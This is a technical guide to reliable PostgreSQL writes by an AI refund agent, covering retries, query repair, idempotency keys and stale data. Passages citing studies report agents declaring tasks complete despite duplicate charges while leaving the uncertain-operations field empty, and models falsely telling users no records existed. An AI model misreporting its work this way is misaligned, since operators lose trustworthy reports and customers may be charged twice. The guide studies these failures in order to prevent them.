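After an error inside a transaction, PostgreSQL rejects every further statement with code 25P02 until the program rolls back. Bytebase's *ERROR 25P02* contrasts this with MySQL and SQL Server, which undo only the failed statement and let the transaction continue. In PostgreSQL, the program must roll back the whole transaction unless it had set a savepoint, which is a marker it can roll back to.

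A retry loop that doesn't roll back the failed transaction can never succeed. Suppose the model misspells a column, receives the error and writes a correct query. The tool sends it over the same connection, and PostgreSQL rejects it with "current transaction is aborted". The model may misread this error as a fault in the corrected query and replace it with a worse one.

This can happen even to an agent that only reads. According to Psycopg's *Transactions management*, the library by default opens a transaction for any statement, including a SELECT. An operator can avoid this by turning on autocommit, which makes each statement its own transaction, and opening a longer transaction only for writes that belong together. The tool should also check the reply when it commits. If a program sends COMMIT after an error, PostgreSQL rolls back and returns ROLLBACK without raising a new error, so a tool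 that doesn't check the reply could report a discarded write as a success.

Savepoints are useful for long jobs in which individual steps may fail. The tool sets a savepoint before each step and rolls back to it after an error, which preserves the earlier steps. The refund agent adds all its rows with one statement, so it doesn't need savepoints.

### Rerunning a whole transaction

In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. For example, one has changed order 17 and needs order 42, while the other has changed order 42 and needs order 17. PostgreSQL cancels one of the transactions, which will probably succeed if it starts again. A serialization failure occurs under the stricter isolation levels, when PostgreSQL can't guarantee that simultaneous transactions would give the same result as running them one after another.

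PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* recommends always retrying after a serialization failure and describes retrying after a deadlock as advisable. The program has to repeat the complete transaction, including the logic that decided which SQL to send. PostgreSQL offers no automatic retry because the server has no access to that logic.

When an agent runs a transaction, part of the logic is in the model. If the model read some balances and chose amounts from them in the same transaction, repeating the UPDATE with the old amounts could be wrong. The retailer's tool already rechecks the refunds and counts the rows inside the write transaction, so it can rerun both steps without the model. If the recheck finds 1,239 double payments instead of 1,240, the tool rolls back and the model has to decide again.

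A duplicate-key error (23505) can mean that two programs picked the same new number at the same moment, in which case a retry with a fresh number works. It can also mean that an earlier attempt already added the row, so the tool should first read the existing row.

### Waiting between attempts

If a server refuses connections because it is overloaded, an immediate retry adds to the load. The usual remedy is exponential backoff, in which the longest possible wait doubles after each failure, with random jitter to spread the attempts out. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which describes the 2026 rules for Amazon's client libraries, uses this formula:

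```text
delay = r × min(20 s, b × 2^k)
```

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, b is the base delay, and k is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The base is 50 milliseconds for brief faults and 1 second if the service has limited the caller's rate. With a base of 1 second, the waits could be:

| Retry | Longest wait | Average wait | Example of r | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
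| 1 | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.62 | 0.62 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 1 s | 0.17 | 0.34 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.88 | 3.52 s |
| 6 | 20 s (32 s without the cap) | 10 s | 0.40 | 8 s |

Random jitter in the wait time matters if many agents fail together. If 200 agents lose their connections when the replica restarts, and all wait exactly 1 second before retrying, the replica receives 200 new connections at once. Jitter spreads them over the whole second.

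Brooker (2022) points out in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff doesn't fix a long-lasting overload. If new requests keep arriving faster than the server can handle them, delaying the old ones only postpones the work.

### How retries multiply

Retries often exist in several layers, which go unnoticed until something fails. Suppose the database library, the tool and the model each make three attempts. A query that always times out then runs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. At 25 seconds each, those runs take 675 seconds of database time, more than the retailer's 600-second limit for the whole run. The 30-second limit on tool calls would interrupt the inner retries, but a harness that resets its timer at every progress report might let them continue.

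Retries also multiply across layers in ordinary software. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes five layers with three tries each, which multiply the load on a failing database by 243. Amazon usually retries at a single point. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests limiting lower layers to at most one retry and leaving the rest to a higher layer.

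The highest layer in a database agent is the model, which is poorly suited to mechanical retries because each one would take a model turn and the model can't time a half-second wait. The retailer therefore has the tool repeat unchanged statements and the model write changed ones. The harness and the library don't retry. Some libraries retry by default, so the operator has to turn this off explicitly. Amazon's, for instance, make up to three attempts unless the operator lowers the maximum to one.

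The tool must also fit all its attempts into the 30-second call. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends passing the remaining time down to each lower layer. If a deadlock ends the first attempt after 4 seconds and the tool waits 1 second, 25 seconds remain. The tool keeps its 5-second margin and gives the second attempt a statement limit of 20 seconds. A 25-second timeout leaves no time for another attempt, which is another reason not to repeat a query that timed out.

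Capping the retries for each call doesn't prevent many calls from retrying at once, so the tool also needs a shared retry budget. Google's example allows a process 60 retries per minute, after which it stops retrying failed requests. Amazon's libraries use a store of 500 tokens. A retry after a brief fault uses 14 tokens, a successful retry returns its tokens, and a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds one. If nothing succeeds, a full store allows 35 of these retries. First attempts use no tokens, so the client can still detect when the service recovers.

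The retailer allows two retries per tool call, six per run and 60 per minute across all its agents. The first two limits are guesses, and the retailer should adjust them after logging real failures.

### Letting the model repair the query

A conventional application usually can't do much about a missing column, but a model can read the error and write a different query. *AskDB* (Phan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of this retry, in which the model receives the database error as text and tries again until a query works.

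Ijaz built and measured a more controlled loop for SQL Query Engine. The system runs the model's query and accepts the result if the query runs without error and returns at least one row. Otherwise, it rolls back if there was an error, then sends the model the query and the full details of any error. The model returns a new query, and the loop runs up to five times. The system ignores the model's own assessment of whether a query is valid. It keeps the best result so far in case later attempts are worse.

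The rule of accepting any result with rows is meant to protect correct queries. *MIRA* (2026) notes in its task definition that a repair step may receive a query that was already correct. A model told to "fix" a query will often change it anyway.

Ijaz tested five models with and without the loop on 437 questions from BIRD, a test set built on large, untidy databases. The counts below follow from the published percentages and the number of answers that went from right to wrong.

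| Model | Right without repair | Newly right | Newly wrong | Right with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 194 | 39 | 19 | 214 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 191 | 35 | 23 | 203 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 162 | 35 | 20 | 177 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 190 | 23 | 24 | 189 |
| Qwen3-32B | 178 | 11 | 17 | 172 |

The largest net gain was 20 questions, or 4.6 percentage points, and two of the five models had small net losses. On a smaller set of 75 questions about invented databases, Llama 4 Scout gained seven correct answers and lost none, while GPT-OSS-120B lost more than it gained. Ijaz attributes the losses to correct queries that returned no rows, which the loop treated as failures. Some losses may also be due to chance, since the model could have written a different first query in each run.

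*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) compared two agents that used the same model to answer questions about 8.6 million crime records from Chicago. The simple agent ran whatever query the model wrote. The other agent checked each query with `EXPLAIN` first and returned any error to the model, which had up to three attempts in total. This agent also had a keyword filter for irrelevant questions.

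The loop repaired all 160 queries that failed their first check. Even so, with the most detailed prompt, the simple agent got 91.5% of 96 questions right and the other got 87.5%, partly because the filter rejected the same eight legitimate questions in every run. For four more questions, on average, the query ran without error but returned the wrong result. `EXPLAIN` can't detect such queries because they are valid.

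Improving the prompt helped more than the retry loop did. With a one-sentence prompt, a third of the simple agent's queries failed, mostly because the model left out the double quotes that this database requires around its upper-case column names. Once the prompt explained the quoting and a few other conventions, only about 1.5% failed. An operator who sees the same error often should add a line to the prompt or the table description before allowing more retries.

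Later attempts also help less. *LitE-SQL* (2025) tested a model trained to correct its own queries and found that accuracy rose with every round, but the first correction brought the largest gain. Missing-column errors were the most common before correction and fell substantially afterward.

### When no rows come back

An empty result can be correct, and PostgreSQL returns no error code for it. After the refund agent has added its adjustments, a search for uncorrected double payments should find nothing, and a loop that tried to repair that query would be searching for double payments that have already been corrected.

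An empty result can also come from a condition that doesn't fit the data. Suppose finance asks for the March double payments to customers in Belgium. The agent filters on `country = 'Belgium'`, but the column contains two-letter codes such as `BE`, so the query is valid but matches nothing.

Mismatches between queries and tables are common even in test data that people have checked. *LLMSQL* (2025) ran the reference queries of WikiSQL, a widely used set of questions with SQL answers, and 49.25% returned no matching data. One cause was different capitalization in the query and the table.

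Models rarely notice the difference by themselves. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied commercial web services, which have the same weakness. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level `vp` and none for `vice_president`, with no error in either case. Twelve models tested in full agent loops detected 12% of these failures and repaired none. In 41% of cases, the model told the user that no such records existed.

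The remedy was to list the accepted values in the tool's machine-readable description. In one comparison, models used a wrong value in all 88 attempts without the list and in none of 89 with it. Similarly, a PostgreSQL column can have an enum type, which permits only listed values, so a query with any other value fails with an error instead of returning nothing. For ordinary text columns, the operator can list the common values in the table description.

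Repeated repair makes a mismatch worse if the loop stops as soon as a query returns rows. The agent might respond to the empty Belgian result by removing the date range, still get nothing, and then remove the country as well. The query now returns every double payment the retailer has ever made, so the loop stops and the agent presents them as the March payments to Belgium. Ijaz's system also lets the model reword the user's question between attempts and carries the new wording forward, so a later check might compare the answer with the wrong question.

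*MCI-SQL* (2026) reduces this risk by giving the model separate instructions for errors, empty results and results that contain no value. If the result is empty, the model should check for overly strict filters, mismatched data formats or wrong joins. If the result contains no value, the model must not add filters just to get one, unless the question calls for them.

The tool has to recognise an empty result even when the query returns a row. A `COUNT` over no matching rows returns one row containing 0, and a `SUM` returns one row with no value, so a test for "at least one row" would accept both. The retailer's tool marks both as empty and allows one diagnostic step, in which the agent looks up which values the filtered columns contain. If `Belgium` isn't among them but `BE` is, the agent corrects the value and keeps every other condition. If the value exists and the joins work without the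 filter, the answer is zero, and the agent reports it along with the conditions it used.

A parser can also compare the repaired query with the original. If a condition has disappeared, the harness asks the model to justify the change or tells the user about it. Nobody seems to have measured how much this check helps, but it would catch the Belgian example.

### What the error message should contain, and when to stop

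The model can repair a query only as well as the error message allows. PostgreSQL's errors can include the code, a main message, further detail, a hint, the position in the query and the names of the table and column. Ijaz passes nearly all of this on, along with a trace of the Python program, which uses up tokens and probably adds little about the query. The retailer's tool leaves out the trace and adds what only the tool knows:

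```text
QUERY FAILED (42703): column "paid_date" does not exist
Position: character 68 of your query
Hint: Perhaps you meant to reference the column "refunds.paid_at".
No data changed. The tool has rolled back the transaction.
The same query will fail again. Change the column name only.
Revisions left: 1 of 2. Time left in this run: 412 s.
```

The line stating that no data changed matters most after a failed write, because without it the agent may proceed as if some of the rows had been written. For a statement timeout, the message should give the time limit and suggest narrowing the date range or checking for a missing join condition. For a denied permission, it should name the table and the operation, and tell the agent to report the problem rather than look for another login.

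The retailer allows two revisions of each query. The tool stops earlier if the model sends the same statement again after an error that retrying can't fix, or if two different queries fail with the same error code on the same table or column. That usually means the model is guessing, and checking the table's structure would be more useful than a third guess. If that doesn't help, the agent reports the last query and error to a person.

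## Handling a write whose outcome is unknown

An error from PostgreSQL means that the statement changed nothing. After a timeout or a broken connection, however, the server may have made the change. The write then has an unknown outcome, and repeating it can do harm.

### One correction that times out

Suppose the agent corrects a single return, number 4821907, by adding a row for 149.90 euros to `adjustments`. The harness waits 30 seconds, receives no reply and reports a timeout. There are three possibilities:

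- The request never reached the server, so the table has no new row.
- The server added the row and committed, but the reply got lost.
- The request is still on its way or still running, so the row will appear later.

The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. If the request was lost, the agent must resend it to correct the double payment. In the other two cases, resending it would take the money from the customer twice.

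In the thread *How to handle failed COMMIT* on a PostgreSQL mailing list, a contributor reproduced the lost reply by altering the server to stop just after processing a COMMIT. The transaction had committed, but the client detected only that the server had closed the connection.

An explicit transaction shortens the period in which a broken connection leaves the outcome of a write unknown. If the connection breaks before the tool sends COMMIT, PostgreSQL rolls back the write. The outcome is unknown only if the connection breaks after the tool sends COMMIT and before it receives the reply. With autocommit, a break at any point during the statement leaves the outcome unknown.

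### How often agents repeat a write

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured what agents do when the outcome of a write is unknown. Li built LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks were ordinary office work, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance department. In most episodes, LIMBO disrupted one chosen write with one of twelve faults. A program then compared a ledger of what actually happened with what the task required. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later.

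The study covered nine models from five companies and 25,930 episodes. Faults that produced a clear error, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, led to duplicates in only 0.4% of episodes. The table gives the results for the harder faults and leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
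|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect and the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect but the server reported a failure | HTTP 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handled lost replies well because they nearly always made a read-back, a query to check whether the write had taken effect. If the write had finished, they found the record and moved on, but if it was still in progress, the query found nothing. In 297 episodes the agent then repeated the write within a minute, and 69% of those episodes ended with a duplicate.

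Waiting longer didn't help the agents either. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating the write created a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose new records take a few minutes to appear in searches. They waited for that documented delay but counted it from the error, before the write had taken effect.

A write that the network delivers twice gives the agent no reason to check anything, since it sees only a success.

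Li also estimated how much each part of the system mattered. For faults that a read-back can settle, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation the analysis could explain. For late and double-delivered writes, the model accounted for 8%, and the service's contract (what the service guarantees, such as whether it recognises repeated requests) accounted for 81%. The harness hardly mattered, since three production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for a minimal loop.

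These percentages apply only once a fault has occurred. The study doesn't measure how often real writes time out, or how many of those are still running, so its results can't be used to predict how many duplicates a retailer would see in a month. Li chose the 90-second delay. All the tasks came from twelve templates, so the margins of error for single models are wide. For late writes, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 25%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 42%. Unlike PostgreSQL, the simulated database keeps the rows it has already added when a batch insert fails halfway, which makes it less safe in that respect.

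### Asking for "exactly once"

Every task in LIMBO ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can resolve and from 58% to 71% for late writes. The retailer should include the sentence in the prompt, since it adds very little text.

It needs careful wording, though. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) gave two OpenAI models similar tasks in which the original write had never happened. With a neutral error message, they completed only 9 of 144, mostly because they didn't send the write again. Retinraj then added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" meant the final effect, not the number of attempts, and the models completed 142 of 144. Li's agents finished 99% of the tasks in which the write had not happened, so the effect depends on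 the wording of the task or on the models. The retailer's prompt asks for exactly one correction per return in the table, however many attempts that takes.

### Why checking alone is not enough

Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that a write executes exactly once if it can be delayed indefinitely. Suppose a service can't recognise repeated requests, and the agent follows a rule for when to check and when to resend. If the original request never arrived, the agent must resend it to finish the task. Suppose the rule makes it do so within ten minutes. If the original was instead delayed for longer than that, the agent's checks would show the same thing, so it would still resend, and the write would execute twice once the original arrived.

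Now suppose the original request is only slow and takes effect after eleven minutes. For the first ten minutes, every read-back is empty, just as it would be if the request had never arrived. The agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it follows the same rule and sends the request again. A minute later the original takes effect too, and there are two corrections.

Waiting longer before repeating the write doesn't solve the problem, because the delay can always be longer than the wait. If the rule waits at most T before repeating, and a new record takes λ to become visible, any delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate.

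The argument fails if the delay has a known upper bound, Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ after sending the request, check once and rely on the answer. The retailer's 28-second transaction limit comes close to providing such a bound, but it doesn't cover the time a command spends waiting in a connection pool or the time a commit spends waiting for a second server to confirm it.

An idempotency key solves the problem without a time limit. The client sends an identifier with the write, and the service carries out each identified write at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent repeats the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation, which means that the write took effect. Late or duplicated copies carry the same key, so they can't make the write take effect again. Li's proof also requires that if a batch stops halfway, a repeat with the same key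 continues from where it stopped.

### Automatic retries, waiting and keys compared

Li tested these remedies on four of the models. The main measure was exactly-once success, the share of episodes in which every required effect happened once and the agent damaged nothing else.

A client library that automatically repeated a request up to three times after a timeout or server error lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. It turned every lost reply into a duplicate write before any result reached the model. The retailer's tool therefore never repeats a write automatically unless the write has a key.

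A wrapper that checks whether a write took effect before repeating it is safer. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposed one whose check returns true, false or unknown. Li's version raised the weakest model's success rate from 59% to 62% but left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%, since that model already checked on its own. Even a wrapper with a perfect view of the current data reached only 80%, because it couldn't detect a request that had yet to take effect.

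Waiting works only if the wait is longer than the delay. The table shows the results for late writes, first with Li's fixed delay and then with delays that varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The times are average episode lengths in simulated minutes.

| Remedy | Success, 90-second delay | Time | Success, varying delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
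| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting two minutes worked better than the keys when the delay was short and known, but when the delay varied, even waiting an hour covered only 82% of cases. The 84% figure depends on the range of delays Li chose, and the delays in a real service could have a longer or shorter tail.

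In LIMBO's normal set-up, only billing and one social platform accepted idempotency keys. When Li let every write accept one, the agents used them in 98% of episodes without being prompted, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late writes and from 74% to 7% for double delivery.

The remaining failures came from missing or changed keys. After a late write, agents repeated the request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. In two cases the model made up a new key for the repeat, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate. When a program attached the keys automatically, exactly-once success reached 99% across all the faults in that test.

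After registering the study's plan, Li added the tests of waiting and of using keys on every write, so these tests are exploratory. The result for reused keys is still convincing because it matches the proof.

### When the agents asked a person

LIMBO's agents could also ask a simulated operator, who looked up what had happened and answered after 15 simulated minutes. On one social platform, the agents had no way to read posts back. When a write there had taken effect or was about to, the frontier models asked the operator in 87% of episodes, and 13% of episodes ended in a duplicate.

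When agents had a read-back, they usually relied on it, and duplicates rose to between 28% and 31%. A read-back that can't show a late write was therefore worse than none, because agents checked it instead of asking. Only one platform in the comparison lacked a read-back, so the exact gap may not apply elsewhere.

When a write took effect but its reply was lost, some agents checked for the new record before trying again. Of these agents, 13.4% created a duplicate if the service showed new records late, compared with 0.8% if it showed them immediately. The retailer's tool should therefore check for the record on the main server, not the replica.

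Li also built a guard that attached keys where the service accepted them, checked before repeating a write and reported unknown outcomes to the model. It raised the weakest model's success from 59% to 76%. But the guard's message also included a promise to check before any identical retry, which made GPT-6 Sol do worse after late writes. The model asked the operator in 3% of those episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The check also couldn't detect a write still in progress. A tool should report that the outcome is unknown without promising a check that can't determine it.

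The agents' final reports usually didn't reveal the problem either. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate. In 80% of these episodes, it both reported completion and left the report's field for uncertain operations empty. The retailer's harness should therefore use its own log to add every write with an unknown outcome to the report.

The simulated operator always told the truth and could see everything. A real one may be asleep or have only the same incomplete data as the agent. When Li set the operator to never answer, the agents' duplicate rate barely changed (26% against 28%), but the study did not test wrong answers.

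### What a key needs to work

An idempotency key prevents duplicate writes only if the service supports it. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small Llama models carried out tasks in which the reply to a write was lost. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve simulated operations supported them. Those three had no duplicates. In a schema migration, a uniqueness constraint in the database blocked the second attempt even without a key.

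The service must also reserve the key as soon as work begins. Retinraj examined a service that records a key only after the write has finished. The service finds no earlier use of the original request's key and starts a slow write. A repeat with the same key arrives before that write finishes, so the service again finds no earlier use and commits the repeat. It then commits the original without checking the key again, so the write happens twice.

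Storing the key and the change in separate transactions can also lead to duplicate writes. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that records agents' actions and saves the completed key after committing the record. If the server commits the record but reports a failure, the system releases the key, and a retry would add a second record. During testing, a database crashed just after a commit and the client received an error, but no client retried, so there was no duplicate. Saving the key in the same transaction as the record would prevent such duplicates.

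Keys can also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the information about a service that a program needs before it can recover safely, including how long the service stores a key, how soon its reads show a change, and how late an accepted request can still take effect. A client's own log can't replace a guarantee that the service doesn't provide.

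Finally, the tool should attach the key itself, which removes the risk of any model choosing the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its valid key and a second key that offered no protection. The model retried with the valid key in 10 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose the valid key.

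The tool then needs a rule for creating keys. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent, the action, its contents and the current time period. The tool has to store that key for later attempts, because recomputing it in a new time period could produce a different one. In *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), each tool's description instead names the input fields for the key. A key built only from such fields protects against a model that makes the same call twice, but it would also block a second identical request that somebody intended. The retailer builds its key from the task and the return number, which avoids both problems because each return needs at most one correction for March.

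### The same protection in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL doesn't accept idempotency keys on ordinary statements, but a table with a unique column can do the same job:

```sql
CREATE TABLE agent_operations (
  operation_id text PRIMARY KEY,
  return_id    bigint NOT NULL,
  amount       numeric(10,2) NOT NULL,
  created_at   timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now()
);
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON agent_operations TO refund_agent;
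```

The model supplies only the return number and the amount. The tool adds the operation ID and sends one statement:

```sql
WITH op AS (
  INSERT INTO agent_operations (operation_id, return_id, amount)
  VALUES ('double-refund-2026-03/4821907', 4821907, 149.90)
  ON CONFLICT (operation_id) DO NOTHING
  RETURNING return_id, amount
)
INSERT INTO adjustments (return_id, amount)
SELECT return_id, amount FROM op;
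```

If the operation ID is absent, the inner part adds it and passes the return number and amount to the outer part, which adds the correction. If the ID already exists, the outer part receives nothing and adds no row. PostgreSQL commits both inserts or neither. Since the check and both inserts are in one statement, even a copy that reaches the server an hour late adds nothing once another copy has committed.

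After a timeout, the tool reconnects to the main server and sends exactly the same statement.

| State of the original request | What the repeat does | What the tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| It never arrived, or PostgreSQL rolled it back | Adds the ID and the correction | Correction added |
| It committed and the reply got lost | Adds nothing | Correction already present, with the time from `agent_operations` |
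| It is still running | Waits for the original to finish | One of the results above, or a lock timeout |

The wait in the last row is normal PostgreSQL behaviour. According to a copy of the PostgreSQL documentation at begriffs open source, an insert that conflicts with an uncommitted row with the same unique value must wait until the other transaction commits or rolls back. The retailer's lock limit ends this wait after 3 seconds. The repeated write has changed nothing at that point, so the tool can pause and send it once more.

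When the repeat adds nothing, the tool reads the stored record and compares its amount with the one in the new request. If the amounts differ, for example 149.90 euros in the record and 194.90 in the request, the model has changed the request under the same ID, and the tool rejects the new request. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes the same check and also proposes storing the ID in the same transaction as the change.

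The operation ID is in a separate table because the finance department may delete a wrong correction from `adjustments` the next morning. If the ID were deleted with it, a late copy of the request could add the correction again. The agent's account can't delete the ID because it has no DELETE permission. The tool should also reject any INSERT into `adjustments` that the model writes itself, since that would bypass the check.

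The full list of 1,240 corrections works the same way, with one operation ID per return. PostgreSQL adds all the rows or none. But a repeat after a successful commit adds no rows, so the tool's check for 1,240 new rows would fail. The tool should instead count how many of the 1,240 operation IDs exist.

PostgreSQL can also report what happened to a particular transaction. The tool saves the transaction's number before it commits and, after reconnecting, passes that number to the `txid_status` function. According to 2ndQuadrant's *Traceable commit for PostgreSQL 10*, the function returns committed, aborted or in progress. Haas, in *Add a txid_status function*, notes that this works only if the program doesn't wait too long to check. In a later thread, *Is txid_status() actually safe?*, a developer doubts whether the documented use is ever safe and shows a test in which the server reused a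 number after a crash. A record in an ordinary table doesn't have this weakness. Vermeulen described that method, using a log record written inside the transaction, more than 22 years ago in *In-doubt window*.

### Updates that are safe to repeat

Some changes, such as setting an amount to a fixed value, need no operation ID because repeating them has no further effect. In LIMBO, frontier models caused no duplicates with writes of this kind. PostgreSQL When It's Not Your Job (2017) describes an update that is unsafe to repeat, which adds 100,000 to an amount just before the server disconnects. If the program runs it again, it may add the money twice.

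A late copy can still do damage if somebody has changed the value in the meantime. Suppose the agent marks an order as shipped, the request gets delayed, and the customer cancels. The late update would mark the cancelled order as shipped. A condition on the old value prevents this:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped'
WHERE order_id = 17 AND status = 'packed';
```

If the repeat matches no row, the tool reads the order before it reports anything, because the first attempt may have worked or somebody may have changed the status.

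### If the outcome stays unknown

The harness saves each request and its operation ID in its own log before sending the request, in case the tool cannot reconnect before its 30 seconds run out or the harness crashes. After a restart, the harness resends each unconfirmed request with its original ID.

Comparing the log with the target system after a crash matters even if duplicates are impossible. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) repeatedly crashed an agent's runtime just after a write had taken effect. A version that had keys and a log but skipped this comparison produced no duplicates. However, it left all 100 writes unresolved, because its records didn't show whether they had happened.

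Until the harness has an answer, the model receives this message:

```text
OUTCOME UNKNOWN: correction of return 4821907, 149.90 euros.
The server did not reply. The correction may or may not exist.
Operation ID: double-refund-2026-03/4821907
Do not make this correction in any other way.
List it as uncertain in your final report.
```

The agent can continue with other returns because they don't depend on this one. If the outcome is still unknown when the payment system is due to collect the money, the harness passes the operation ID and the request to a person.

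The payment system needs the same protection when it charges the customer, and a table in the retailer's database can't provide it. The outcome of a charge may also be undecided for a while. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates payments that a merchant has submitted but that have neither succeeded nor failed, so even the most authoritative query returns "unknown". Resubmitting such a payment under its original reference is harmless if it later succeeds, but using a new reference creates a second charge. The payment system should therefore send the operation ID with every charge, and the retailer has to confirm that its payment provider recognises repeats and for how long.

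## Handling data that is stale, partial or contradictory

An agent can do harm even when every write is confirmed, if the data behind a write is out of date or wrong. Retrying doesn't help if the source returns the same old value. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed agents' runs with altered tool results. For the weakest of their five agents, a retry rule raised success after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. When the tool returned outdated data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy they tried.

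### Five problems and how they show

| Problem | Example at the retailer | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging replica | The agent adds a correction on the main server and can't find it on the replica | The two servers disagree, then agree a few seconds later |
| Row changed after the agent read it | An employee corrects a double payment by hand while the model is writing its query | No sign, unless the write checks for it |
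| Changed table structure | A developer renames `amount`, or starts storing cents in it | An error for the new name, no sign for the new unit |
| Job finished in only one system | `adjustments` contains a correction, but the payment system never charged the customer | A row in one system with no partner in the other |
| Contradictory records | `refunds` lists two payments for a return, and the payment provider's statement lists one | The values still differ after any delay has passed |

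Replica lag is the easiest of these problems to test for. PostgreSQL numbers every position in its log of changes, so the tool can note the main server's position after a commit and wait until the replica has applied the log up to that point. The age of the last change on the replica is a cruder measure, because it keeps growing when there are no new changes, even if the replica is fully up to date.

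When the agent first reads a table, the tool can save the column names and types, then check inside the write transaction that they haven't changed. This catches a renamed column but not one whose values switch from euros to cents, so developers should rename a column when its meaning changes.

Finding half-finished jobs requires comparing the two systems. Suppose the retailer matches its 1,240 adjustments against the payment system's charges by operation ID and finds 1,198 pairs. The charges for the other 42 may be waiting for the next collection, or the customers' banks may have refused them. The agent can't tell which from the database alone, so it shouldn't add those adjustments again.

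### Why agents widen the gap between reading and writing

Database researchers knew about the problem of stale data long before language models. A person may open a record in a web form and save a change some minutes later, when someone else may already have changed the record. *O|R|P|E* (2023) simulated transactions with such a pause and reports that only 1% to 3% would have committed without its method of adapting to conflicts.

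An agent pauses like this before nearly every write. *Position* (2026), which argues for better coordination between agents, contrasts database transactions that take microseconds with model steps that take seconds to minutes. Suppose the retailer's employees correct double payments by hand at random times, on average once every ten minutes. If an ordinary program reads the list and writes 5 milliseconds later, the chance of a correction in between is about 1 in 120,000. If a model takes 40 seconds, the chance is about 6%, and over a ten-minute run it is about 63%.

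Old results also stay in the context window. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a model keeps using a value it has read until it reads the value again or the harness reports a change. They recorded an example with two agents on a live system. One agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of some software, and it started by listing them. The other had to make a test copy of one service. It read the service's version 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds, the repair agent fixed the three services on its list, which it had made before the copy existed. Neither agent overwrote anything the other wrote, and both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version.

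The harness can notify the model when data changes. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), one version of the harness adds an alert to the next tool result when a file has changed, and leaves the correction to the agent. Lyu and colleagues rely on similar notices. In 5% of trials, a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, misjudged whether a notice mattered. That error rate is acceptable if the notices are only used to prompt a second look, but too high if they are used to protect payments.

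Many agents never face this problem, but the refund agent reads shared data and then writes to it in every task. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched recorded runs of multi-agent systems and found that only a small fraction did so.

### What a snapshot covers

By default, each PostgreSQL statement reads the latest committed data. If an employee commits a correction after the agent counts the double payments but before it adds up their amounts, the count and the sum will be based on different data.

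The stricter Repeatable Read setting uses snapshot isolation, which means every statement in a transaction reads the data as it stood at the transaction's first query. If the transaction tries to update a row that someone else has changed since then, PostgreSQL cancels the transaction. This prevents a lost update, in which one writer overwrites another's change without having seen it.

But the protection ends with the transaction, and as Zhang notes, no lock covers the data in the agent's context window. The refund agent reads in one transaction and writes in another, so the write gets a new snapshot that already includes the employee's change, and PostgreSQL finds no conflict.

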